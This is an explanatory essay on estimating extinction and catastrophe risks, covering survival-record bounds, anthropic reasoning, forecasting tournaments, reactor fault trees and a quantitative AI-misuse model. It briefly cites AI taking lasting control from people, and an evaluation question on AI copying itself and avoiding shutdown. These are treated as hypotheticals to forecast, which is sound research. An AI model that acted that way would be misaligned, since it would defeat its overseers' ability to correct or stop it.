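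The limit of 1 in 870,000 is less reliable because the highest estimate for mammals exceeds it. It also depends on counting the whole two million years of *Homo* as survival, although several species in the genus died out during that time.

Mass extinctions and large asteroid strikes are far rarer than any of these limits would allow. The fossil record contains 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, about one every 30 million years. Asteroids at least 5 km across strike about once every six million years. Super-eruptions are the exception. If they occur every 17,000 years, as Rougier and colleagues estimated, humans have lived through about a dozen. That shows most were survivable, but it doesn't rule out a substantial risk of extinction from each one. Even if each eruption had a 17% chance of causing extinction, humans would have had about a one in ten chance of surviving all twelve.

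### Estimating a rate from zero events

A forecaster often needs a best estimate as well as an upper limit. Dividing zero events by the number of years gives a risk of zero, which is rarely believable for something that clearly could happen. The usual example is nuclear war, which has not occurred in the 81 years since 1945.

The *rule of three* gives a quick upper limit on yearly risk after *n* years with no events. The limit is the risk that would leave only a 5% chance of seeing no events in that time. It is about 3/*n*, since ln(1/0.05) is almost exactly 3. The limit is 3.7% a year after 81 years and 1 in 67,000 a year after 200,000 years.

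To get a best estimate, Bayesian statisticians start with a *prior*, a probability distribution that describes their beliefs before they see the record. A common choice for a yearly probability is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which acts like *a* + *b* imaginary years containing *a* events. After *n* real years with *k* events, the average estimate is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Beta(0.5, 0.5), known as the Jeffreys prior, is a standard default. It is equivalent to adding one imaginary year with half a war to the record, so after 81 peaceful years the estimate is 0.5/82, or 0.61% a year. The table compares it with two other priors. Beta(1, 1) treats every yearly probability as equally likely at the start, while Beta(1, 999) represents the view of someone already fairly confident that the risk is about 0.1% a year.

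| Prior | Estimate after 81 years with no events | Estimate after 200,000 years with no events |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.5, 0.5) | 0.61% | 1 in 400,000 |
| Beta(1, 1) | 1.2% | 1 in 200,000 |
| Beta(1, 999) | 0.093% | 1 in 201,000 |

After 81 years of peace since 1945, the highest estimate is 13 times the lowest. The third forecaster's estimate has barely fallen, from 0.1% to 0.093%. After 200,000 years the estimates differ only by a factor of two, but that factor remains however much longer the peace lasts, because when *k* is zero the numerator comes entirely from the prior.

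The Jeffreys prior also gives a very wide 90% interval for the yearly risk of nuclear war, from about 0.002% to 2.3%. Treating 0.61% as the known risk gives a 46% chance of war within a century, whereas averaging over the whole range of possible risks gives 33%. Averaging is correct if the yearly risk is constant but unknown. It gives a lower figure because some of the 0.61% comes from high risks that would probably produce a war early in the century, and a second or third war does not add to the chance of at least one.

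How the forecaster defines the event can matter as much as the prior. The United States used nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, and a count that starts just afterwards excludes those attacks. Including 1945 as a year with one event triples the Jeffreys estimate, to 1.8%. Excluding it is defensible, since Japan had no nuclear weapons and a war between two nuclear powers would be a different kind of event.

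Near misses can add information. Graves, in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon*, counted two major crises, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 and a Soviet false alarm in 1983. They were 21 years apart, and another 36 years passed without a third, which gives an estimated average gap of 57 years. Graves then assumed a distribution for the chance that such a crisis leads to nuclear war, and estimated an 11% chance of war within 40 years, or about 0.3% a year, half the Jeffreys estimate. But the average gap is based on a single completed interval, and the chance of escalation is again an assumption, so the estimate still depends on guesswork, though at a different step.

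### The anthropic shadow

*Observation selection*, the problem Tegmark and Bostrom raised about the collider safety argument, is the bias that arises because only survivors can examine the record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that it makes people underestimate the hazards that could have prevented them from existing. For example, nobody could find a crater left on Earth by a 100 km asteroid within the last million years, however common such asteroids were, because the impact would have left no one to find it.

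They illustrate the bias with a catastrophe that has probability *P* of happening in some past period and that humans survive with probability *Q*. Given that humans are here, the probability that it happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If *P* is one half and *Q* is one tenth, the catastrophe strikes 1,000 out of 2,000 planets like Earth and leaves survivors on 100 of those it strikes. Of the 1,100 planets that still have inhabitants, 100, or 9%, have had the catastrophe. The true probability, 50%, is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as *Q* approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history can give no confidence about events that would certainly cause extinction.

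They limit the claim to hazards that could have destroyed humans or their ancestors, are uncertain enough, and have frequencies estimated mostly from records on Earth. Astronomers can judge the risk from a passing black hole by surveying nearby stars, so the bias hardly affects that estimate. The bias also does little to explain the nuclear peace, because most nuclear wars would leave many people alive to remember them.

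Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far the bias could loosen their own limits by modelling the time humans needed to become observers, meaning creatures able to study their own record. If this took a single chance step, equally likely in any year, the limit of 1 in 87,000 loosens to 1 in 53,000 at most. Where extinction is common, the few lineages that produce observers do so early, and those observers look back on a short past, so a long past is still evidence against a high risk.

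The limit disappears only if becoming an observer takes a nearly fixed period of almost 200,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago but spread through Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago, which suggests the timing could have varied a lot.

### Thomas's reply

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that no correction is needed, even in the fixed-period case. He agrees that past catastrophes are unusually rare among planets that survived, but says the shadow argument leaves out the fact that survival is itself evidence that catastrophes are rare. In his view, the two effects cancel.

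Suppose, using the numbers from the 2010 example, that the record covers 11 periods with one eruption, which humans survived. The chance of an eruption per period could be 1 in 11, as the record suggests, or 1 in 2. If humans have a 1 in 10 chance of surviving each eruption, their chance of surviving all 11 periods is 39% at the lower rate and 0.14% at the higher rate. Survival alone therefore favours the lower rate by 281 to 1. Given survival, finding just one eruption favours the higher rate by 3.9 to 1, which is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues describe. Together, survival and the single eruption favour the lower rate by 72 to 1. An observer on a planet where eruptions never threatened survival would get the same ratio from the same record.

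Thomas uses such an observer to make the philosophical point. Jack lives on Earth and Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered that Earth's inhabitants had died out. But both know the full history of Earth's eruptions, and the only thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is that he is Jack. Thomas sees no reason why that should make Jack's estimate differ from Jill's.

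This step depends on when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Thomas develops a principle for this in *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (2021). Someone who didn't know which person they were, and then found out, would shift their belief towards worlds with fewer people, because each person is a larger share of a small population. Eruptions affect how many people ever live, so the answer can depend on whether people match their beliefs to the chances before or after learning who they are. Thomas matches them afterwards, and accepts that others will dispute this.

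The blog post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* reaches a similar conclusion from a rival principle, the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were drawn at random from all observers who actually exist. The post compares two worlds that are initially equally likely, one with a 1% chance of avoiding nuclear extinction in the Cold War and one with a 90% chance. Someone who finds themselves alive afterwards should assign only a 1.1% probability to being in the dangerous world. Thomas's conclusion therefore seems to depend less on his own principle, at least in simple cases.

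Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still accepts the anthropic shadow and argues that it could shorten the Earth's expected habitable future by one or two orders of magnitude in most plausible cases. He also argues that a sterilising catastrophe might be long overdue, so that a small human action could trigger it. If Thomas is right, a long past without such a catastrophe is ordinary evidence against one being overdue.

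On Thomas's account, the limits of 1 in 87,000 and 1 in 14,000 need no correction, and the observed frequency of survivable disasters is a fair estimate of their true rate when the record is long. Tegmark and Bostrom's correction to the collider safety argument is also unnecessary on this account. They ruled out an average wait of less than 2.5 billion years for an event that would destroy every planet in the region. Thomas uses survival directly as evidence and gets a stricter limit of 4.5 billion years.

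Ordinary survivorship bias remains a problem. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet learns almost nothing from finding that none has had a fatal heart attack, because the researcher chose people who were still alive. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and watched them all reach 100, the result would be good evidence for the diet. An analyst who chooses countries or technologies *because* they avoided disaster likewise learns almost nothing from their survival.

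### Whether ancient survival still applies to pandemics

Even an unbiased record is useful only if the risk has not risen since. David Manheim argued in 2018, in an article that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite, that earlier analysts had been too quick to infer a low risk from the scarcity of extreme natural pandemics. He said they had neglected selection biases in the historical data and changes in the underlying risk. Thomas's reply addresses only the selection biases. The underlying risk is not stationary, because population density, travel and medicine have all changed.

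For most of the 200,000 years, people lived in small, scattered groups. Infections need many people living close together to survive and evolve, as Kenny (2021) notes in *Are We Entering a New Age of Pandemics?*, and even inefficient early farming supported ten or twenty times as many people per square mile as nomadic life. A disease that once wiped out a single isolated band could now travel between continents in a day.

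The limit on annual risk weakens quickly if only the more relevant years count. Over the roughly 10,000 years since farming began, an annual risk of 1 in 4,300 would leave a one in ten chance of survival, so that is the limit. The same calculation for the about 75 years of mass air travel gives a limit of 1 in 33 a year, which is too high to be reassuring.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues answer that the older record still shows how much modern conditions would need to have raised the risk. For natural disease to have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing human extinction each year, modern conditions must have multiplied the ancient risk by more than 14 under their most cautious limit, or by more than 870 under their strictest. An 870-fold increase would need a strong argument, but a 14-fold increase is harder to dismiss because population density alone has risen by at least that much, though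 nobody knows how extinction risk varies with density.

Medicine, however, reduces the risk. Thorstad points out in *Exaggerating the risks* that people today are less vulnerable than their ancestors in some ways as well as more vulnerable in others, and that disease has rarely driven mammals extinct. Manheim's argument is therefore a reason to widen the range of risk estimates for natural pandemics in both directions, but not, by itself, to raise the central estimate.

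### Hazards that are newer than the record

For a hazard that people created recently, almost none of the 200,000 years count. Let *h* be its yearly risk of causing extinction and *t* the number of years it has existed. The chance that humanity would have survived until now is then

e^(−mT) × e^(−ht)

Nuclear weapons have existed for about 81 years. If they posed an extinction risk of one in 1,000 a year, the second factor would be 92%, so humanity's survival to date would be nearly as likely with that risk as without it. Yet one in 1,000 is 87 times the limit for all natural hazards combined. For a hazard that does not exist yet, such as an AI system able to take lasting control from people, *t* is zero and the second factor is 1 whatever the value of *h*, so the survival record places no limit on the risk. A separate argument, that no past invention has caused extinction, depends on whether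 AI belongs in the same class as those inventions.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues conclude that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones, but acknowledge that this conclusion relies far more on speculation. They cite President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 caused extinction, the lower figure would imply an extinction risk of one in 3,000 that year, more than four times their most cautious limit on natural risk. If only one in 100,000 did, the risk would be one in 300,000, below both limits based on 200,000 years. No survival record can show which assumption is closer to the truth.

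## Experiments on forecasting by analogy

When records don't usefully limit estimates of a new hazard, forecasters rely on judgement, and people often judge unfamiliar cases by comparing them with familiar ones. Researchers have tested whether such comparisons improve forecasts on questions whose answers they could check.

### Structured analogies

Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, first measured how well people predict conflicts without any formal method. They collected 106 expert and 169 novice forecasts of eight real conflicts, including a disguised version of a 1970s border dispute between Iraq and Syria and a dispute between football players and management. According to INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, experts correctly predicted the parties' decisions 32% of the time, compared with 29% for undergraduates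 and 28% for guessing. Experts with more experience did no better than those with less.

Telling people to think harder, or more statistically, did not improve their forecasts. Green and Armstrong asked some novices to assume there were 100 similar situations and to say how often each decision would occur. Their forecasts were no more accurate than those of novices who just picked a decision. Wharton Magazine's *How to Decide U.S. Policy in Iran, North Korea, Egypt, Libya* describes later work in which participants thought through the parties' roles before answering. Naval postgraduate students scored 31% and second-year students of organisational behaviour scored 33%.

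*Structured analogies for forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2007) asked experts to list past conflicts that resembled the target, rate how similar each one was, and match its outcome to one of the decisions the parties in the target might make. An administrator then derived a forecast from these answers. For a strike, an expert might list three earlier strikes and rate one as by far the closest. If the employer gave way in that one, the administrator could forecast that this employer would too. Because the administrator derives the forecast, the expert cannot list the cases and then ignore them.

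This procedure was right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for unaided experts. Experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one were right 60% of the time. Collaboration did not improve accuracy.

Experts who can recall two parallels may know more, or may have been working on a conflict of a common type, so the 60% figure does not show that a second analogy or direct experience causes better forecasts. There were only eight conflicts, so two that happened to have excellent parallels could account for the whole rise from 32% to 46%. Still, general experience had made no difference in the earlier study, so familiarity with a specific comparable case may matter more than years in the field.

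Role-playing also works as a forecasting aid. In related experiments, people acted out the parties' roles and interacted with one another. Forecasts based on their decisions were right 62% of the time, compared with 45% for structured analogies.

Structured analogies also cannot predict an outcome that none of the listed cases had. Any list of past human inventions contains only cases that humanity survived, so a forecast based on the closest match will always be survival, whether the true risk is one in ten or one in a million.

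### Inside and outside views

In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo gave the use of base rates its best-known name, the *outside view*. Someone who takes the outside view starts from what happened in similar cases and sets aside most details of the case at hand, such as the plan and the likely obstacles. Someone who takes the *inside view* forecasts from those details.

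A team that included Kahneman was writing a school curriculum in Israel and expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of comparable teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team took eight years. The expert had known the base rate but had not used it in his own estimate.

Construction budgets show how large the errors of the inside view can be. In 2002 Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Costs exceeded estimates by an average of 28% overall, 45% for rail and 20% for roads, and the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. Because the error was stable, planners could correct for it. Under British guidance from 2004, based on Flyvbjerg's data, rail planners were to add 40% to their estimates for a 50% chance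 of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

These overruns show how large the error is, but not how much more accurate planners become by correcting for it. Flyvbjerg also argues that some planners deliberately understate costs to win approval, so part of the error may not come from poor judgement. Some direct evidence comes from an experiment in which 55 people with partial expertise forecast whether very large projects would meet their objectives. A simplified version of structured analogies improved their accuracy over unaided judgement.

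### Training people to use base rates

The Good Judgment Project provides stronger evidence because it randomly assigned people to training. The project, a research team, competed in forecasting tournaments that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Each year participants could answer 100 to 150 questions, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date. Some first took a course of no more than an hour on base rates, comparison classes, averaging, updating on new evidence and common biases.

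The project graded forecasts with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened, summed over the possible outcomes. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 70% to an event that happens scores 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Trained forecasters' scores were 10% better than untrained forecasters' in the first year, and 12%, 6% and 7% better in the next three. Cutting a score of 0.18 by 10% is equivalent to raising the 70% forecast to about 71.5%, so the gain was consistent but modest.

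It is less clear how much of the gain came from base rates. In the first year, a separate group learned to challenge assumptions, identify causes and imagine best and worst cases. Its scores improved by 11%, about the same as the 10% for the course that taught base rates. In the fourth year, trained forecasters marked which principles they had used in their explanations, and their forecasts were more accurate when they cited comparison classes. But forecasters chose when to cite them, and may have done so mainly on questions that had good comparisons.

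Nikolopoulos reports preliminary evidence, from a pool of 314 experts, that just 20 minutes of training can increase the number who qualify as *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record on short-range questions. Their skill is real, but the Good Judgment Project's questions had horizons of only a few weeks to several months, according to *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021).

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

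In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a forecasting tournament on human extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how experts and superforecasters debated the largest threats to humanity over four months. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants forecast first alone, then in separate groups of experts and superforecasters, and then in mixed groups, with 59 questions to debate.

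The organisers could not pay anyone for correctly predicting extinction. For questions beyond 2030 they used *reciprocal scoring*, in which participants also predict what the others will forecast and earn more if they predict it well. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had proposed such measures because feedback on existential risk arrives too slowly for ordinary scoring. The organisers also gave prizes for good written arguments.

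The table gives median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
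| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes AI as the topic on which experts and superforecasters were furthest apart in percentage points. The gap was hardly unusual in relative terms, since the experts' estimate of extinction risk was 7.9 times the superforecasters' for AI and 7.4 times for nuclear weapons. People who gave high estimates for one threat also tended to give high estimates for the others, which suggests that part of the gap comes from general attitudes to risk rather than evidence about AI.

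We can compare forecasts of natural pandemics with historical records. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance of a catastrophe from natural pathogens by 2100. The corrected epidemic curve of Marani and colleagues gives a chance of about 1.2% if the deaths occur within one year and 3.6% if they are spread evenly over five. The superforecasters' figure is slightly low but of the right order of magnitude. No similar record exists for checking the AI estimates.

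Disagreement about how soon powerful AI would arrive explains only part of the gap between superforecasters and experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports a follow-up question in which participants were asked to assume human-level AI by 2070. Superforecasters who answered it raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

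### Why debate changed few minds

Four months of argument did not materially change either side's views. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, especially where no result would soon prove them wrong. Strong believers in AI risk made unusually extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term, and they overestimated others' forecasts of AI risk.

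The format may also have contributed. Participants commenting on the institute's announcement recalled slow written exchanges and hard-to-follow notes. One commenter pointed out that 51% of experts dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. The experts were also not a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and the movement has long treated AI as a major threat.

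Success at reciprocal scoring also doesn't settle which group to believe. The participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of AI extinction risk, with medians of 0.088% for the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% for the top fifth of experts, though the latter group had only five people. Superforecasters' advantage in this scoring came from predicting one another, which may be easier in a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. Participants can also score well by predicting a mistake that everyone shares.

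The phrasing of a question can affect estimates far more than any argument does. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, cites the institute's survey of 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave a median 5% chance of extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, the institute showed respondents examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million.

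The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. Experts and superforecasters are probably less suggestible, but the tournament did not test this. Its background material also listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, which could have influenced people with no firm view.

In 2023 the institute ran a smaller and more intensive debate, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Over eight weeks, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics read material and debated in writing and on video calls. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the worried group 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Of six worried participants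 who lowered their estimates, three credited the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI risk, not the debate.

Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main obstacle. Both groups also thought AI would very probably exceed human performance in most economically relevant fields by 2100, with medians of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the worried. They differed more on what would follow. Sceptics reasoned from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried group from the fate of less intelligent species after humans arrived. The debate was now about which reference class to use, and more forecasting practice does not resolve that question.

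Participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, so the two sides could watch the same events until 2030 and still disagree widely.

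### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The first results cover 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date within a question separately. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* that both groups underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters underestimated it more.

| AI result | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
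|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On each of these four questions, the experts gave the actual result two to four times as much probability. If the results were independent, together they would favour the experts' forecasts by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models drove all four, so the combined evidence is much closer in strength to that from a single question.

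Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. It actually cost $7.50. Experts also overestimated how much carbon dioxide would be removed from the air by more than superforecasters did. Across all the scored questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

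Individual participants easily outperformed educated members of the public, but did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but not the trend rule.

Short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so the results offer little reason to favour either side's estimates for 2100. The experts' AI forecasts were more accurate, which gives some reason to think the superforecasters' dates for powerful AI were too late. But superforecasters put extinction risk at only 1% even when told to assume human-level AI by 2070, so correcting their timelines would not by itself raise their estimate to the experts' 3%.

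A 2025 panel run by the same institute had a similar problem with AI progress. Its biosecurity experts put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but tests found that it had done so by April 2025. The institute has since set up a panel that repeatedly surveys experts about AI, so it can score their forecasts as outcomes become known.

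The choice of AI experts can affect the result. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey from February 2025 in which the experts least familiar with AI safety research were also the least concerned about catastrophe. A single survey cannot show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or whether people who already worry are more likely to learn them.

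### Why good scores say little about one in a thousand

A forecaster could do very well in these tournaments and still be poor at judging very small probabilities, because the Brier score barely penalizes errors in them. If an event's true chance is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the expected penalty for the error is 2(*p* − *q*)². Saying 1% when the truth is 0.1% adds only 0.00016, even though the forecast is ten times too high. Saying 60% when the truth is 70% adds 0.02, more than 120 times as much.

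There are also far too few questions. Suppose all 38 scored questions had been about unrelated disasters, and forecasters had given each a one in 1,000 chance. The probability that none of the disasters happened would have been 96% if the forecasters were right, and still 68% if the true chance of each was 1%. By the rule of three, about 300 such questions would have to pass without a disaster before a true chance of 1% looked implausible. It would take about 3,000 to reject one in 1,000 in favour of a smaller chance.

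Even 3,000 questions would test only the kinds of event they covered. Most scored questions concern things with a history, such as missile tests, hydrogen prices and benchmark scores, so forecasters can start from a base rate or a trend. Doing well on these questions shows skill at using a reference class, but it doesn't show that someone can estimate the risk of an event that has none. Karger and colleagues acknowledge limits on what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

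## Estimates assembled from scenarios and base rates, from reactors to AI misuse

A catastrophe may have no precedent even though the steps leading to it are familiar. In the early 1970s no nuclear power plant had suffered a full meltdown, but pumps, valves and generators had failed often enough to estimate how frequently they fail. A *scenario model* uses this kind of evidence. It splits a catastrophe into steps, gives each step a probability and combines the probabilities into an overall estimate.

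### The Reactor Safety Study

The first American estimates of reactor risk came from expert opinion. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that 3,400 people could die if a reactor suddenly lost its coolant and both the emergency cooling and the containment failed. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year. The commission admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

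By 1971 NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed ways to calculate such probabilities from the failures of individual parts. The commission, which promoted nuclear power, wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely. It paid for a three-year, $3 million project under Norman Rasmussen of MIT and Saul Levine of its own staff. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had since taken over reactor regulation, published the results as the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975).

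The study combined two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with something going wrong, such as the loss of power from the grid, and branches forward according to whether each safety system works. A *fault tree* starts with a failure, such as "no emergency power", and works backward to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. Its result supplies the probability for a branch of the event tree. Where several things must all fail, the analyst multiplies their probabilities. Where any one failure is enough, the analyst subtracts the chance of no failures from one:

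all must fail: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

any one is enough: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a plant loses grid power once every 20 years. It has two diesel generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing to start. If both fail, there is a 1 in 10 chance that nobody restores power before the core melts. The annual probability of a meltdown by this route is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1, or one in two million. Records of power cuts, generator tests and repair times are enough to calculate it.

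### Steps that share a cause

The multiplication assumes that the two generators fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each generator's failures come from something that disables both, such as contaminated fuel. The chance that both fail is then 0.001 + 0.009², or about 1 in 925 instead of 1 in 10,000, and the annual risk rises about 11-fold to one in 185,000. A third generator would cut the risk another 100-fold if failures were independent, but here it would hardly help, because the shared cause would still disable all three about once in 1,000 attempts.

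A shared cause can also link different parts of the tree. For example, a flood expected once in 1,000 years might cut the grid connection and disable the generators. If crews then have an even chance of restoring power in time, flooding alone adds a risk of one in 2,000 a year, which is 1,000 times the original estimate.

The analysts knew about this problem, and part of an appendix to the NRC study covers "common mode failures." In March 1975, months before the study was published, a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cable insulation. The fire damaged about 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems, though operators kept the core covered by other means. Cables for systems that would have looked separate on a diagram ran through the same space.

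### The estimate against the accident record

The study put the probability of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. Since then, three accidents have melted cores at large power plants: Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986, and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, where three reactor cores melted. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, about 5,000 of them in the United States.

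| What the analyst counts | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least this many if the study was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Melted reactors worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Accidents in the United States | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |

The record is worse than the study predicted when accidents are counted, but three accidents are too few to show whether the estimate was wrong, since they are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300. Counting reactors instead seems to refute the estimate, but this treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as independent when one tsunami caused them all. Chernobyl is also a doubtful test, because the study analysed American designs and Chernobyl's was very different. A broader definition, however, would raise the count, because some fuel also melted at the French plant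 of Saint-Laurent in 1969 and 1980.

Critics attacked the study long before this record existed. An outside review reported in September 1978 that the study had "greatly understated" its uncertainties, and the NRC disavowed the executive summary. The NRC now acknowledges that limited data made the calculations uncertain, while the summary presented very low probabilities with unwarranted confidence.

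A reactor at Three Mile Island melted down two months after the disavowal. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), the agency's own history of the episode, describes the accident as rescuing the study. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the rupture of a large pipe, which had preoccupied designers. At Three Mile Island a valve stuck open, and operators made the leak worse by cutting back the emergency cooling water. The study's trees had identified the right kind of accident, even though their estimate of the overall probability was very uncertain.

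### Learning from near misses

The outside review also led NRC to set up a programme in 1979 to study near misses, which it calls precursors. For each event, NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* calculates either the probability that the core would have been damaged, given what had already gone wrong, or how much a fault raised the probability of core damage. The analyst marks the failed parts in the tree and recalculates.

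Suppose inspectors find that one of the two generators in the first example had been broken for 90 days. A power cut in that period would have left the plant dependent on the other generator. The fault would have added about a 1 in 82,000 chance of a meltdown, far above the 1 in a million threshold at which the NRC counts degraded equipment as a precursor. The agency's precursors from 2024 include faults in emergency diesel generators at the Susquehanna, North Anna and FitzPatrick plants.

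Operating records can also correct the estimated probability of a step. Suppose the 1 in 100 chance of a generator failing comes from one failure in 100 attempts to start one, and the next 200 attempts produce five more. The estimate rises to six in 300, or 2%. If the two generators fail independently, the estimated chance that both fail quadruples.

The score for a near miss comes from the same tree as the original estimate, so a route the analysts overlooked gets no score until an event such as the Browns Ferry fire draws attention to it. The method also depends on plants reporting their faults, because a regulator that heard only about meltdowns would have almost no data with which to update the estimate.

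### SaferAI's method for AI misuse

In December 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit, adapted this approach to AI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, mainly use cyberattacks as their example, and calculate harm as

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

The first task is to write a scenario. For cyberattacks, the analysts combined types of attacker, target and method to get 560 possibilities. They kept a small set that were plausible, mostly had precedents and covered the main ways AI could help. In one scenario, a ransomware group attacks a small or medium-sized business. The analysts split this attack into steps, such as running malicious code on the victim's computers and copying its files.

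They then set a baseline, which is the risk from attackers who use little or no AI. The numbers come from incident reports, case studies and statistics where these exist, and experts in the field review them.

To estimate how AI changes a step, the analysts choose a *benchmark*, a standard set of test tasks for AI, and rank its tasks by difficulty. They ask experts to suppose that a certain task is the hardest an AI system can solve reliably, and to estimate how often attackers with that system would succeed at the step. They repeat the question for about five tasks to produce a curve relating benchmark scores to the probability of success. The experts follow a structured elicitation process, in which they discuss their estimates and then revise them. One scenario can take a month of part-time work, so the analysts have also tried using language models as simulated experts.

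A computer then draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, combines them and repeats the process many times to produce a range for the total. Because the factors are multiplied, modest increases in each can raise the total substantially. If AI increased the number of attackers by 20%, attempts by 50%, the success rate by 50% and the harm per success by 20%, annual harm would more than triple (1.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 3.24). AI has the most room to raise the success rate at the hardest steps. Improving a step that already succeeds 90% of the time can raise the total by at most 11%, whereas improving one that succeeds 10% of the time could in principle raise it tenfold.

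### The test with falsified estimates

Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review would catch bad numbers. They altered three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario, rewrote the reasons to match, and gave the scenario to one cybersecurity expert. They told him that some values might be false, but not which ones.

| Step | Original estimate | Falsified estimate | Reviewer's comment |
|---|---|---|---|
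| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high; perhaps 60% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 90% | A little high |
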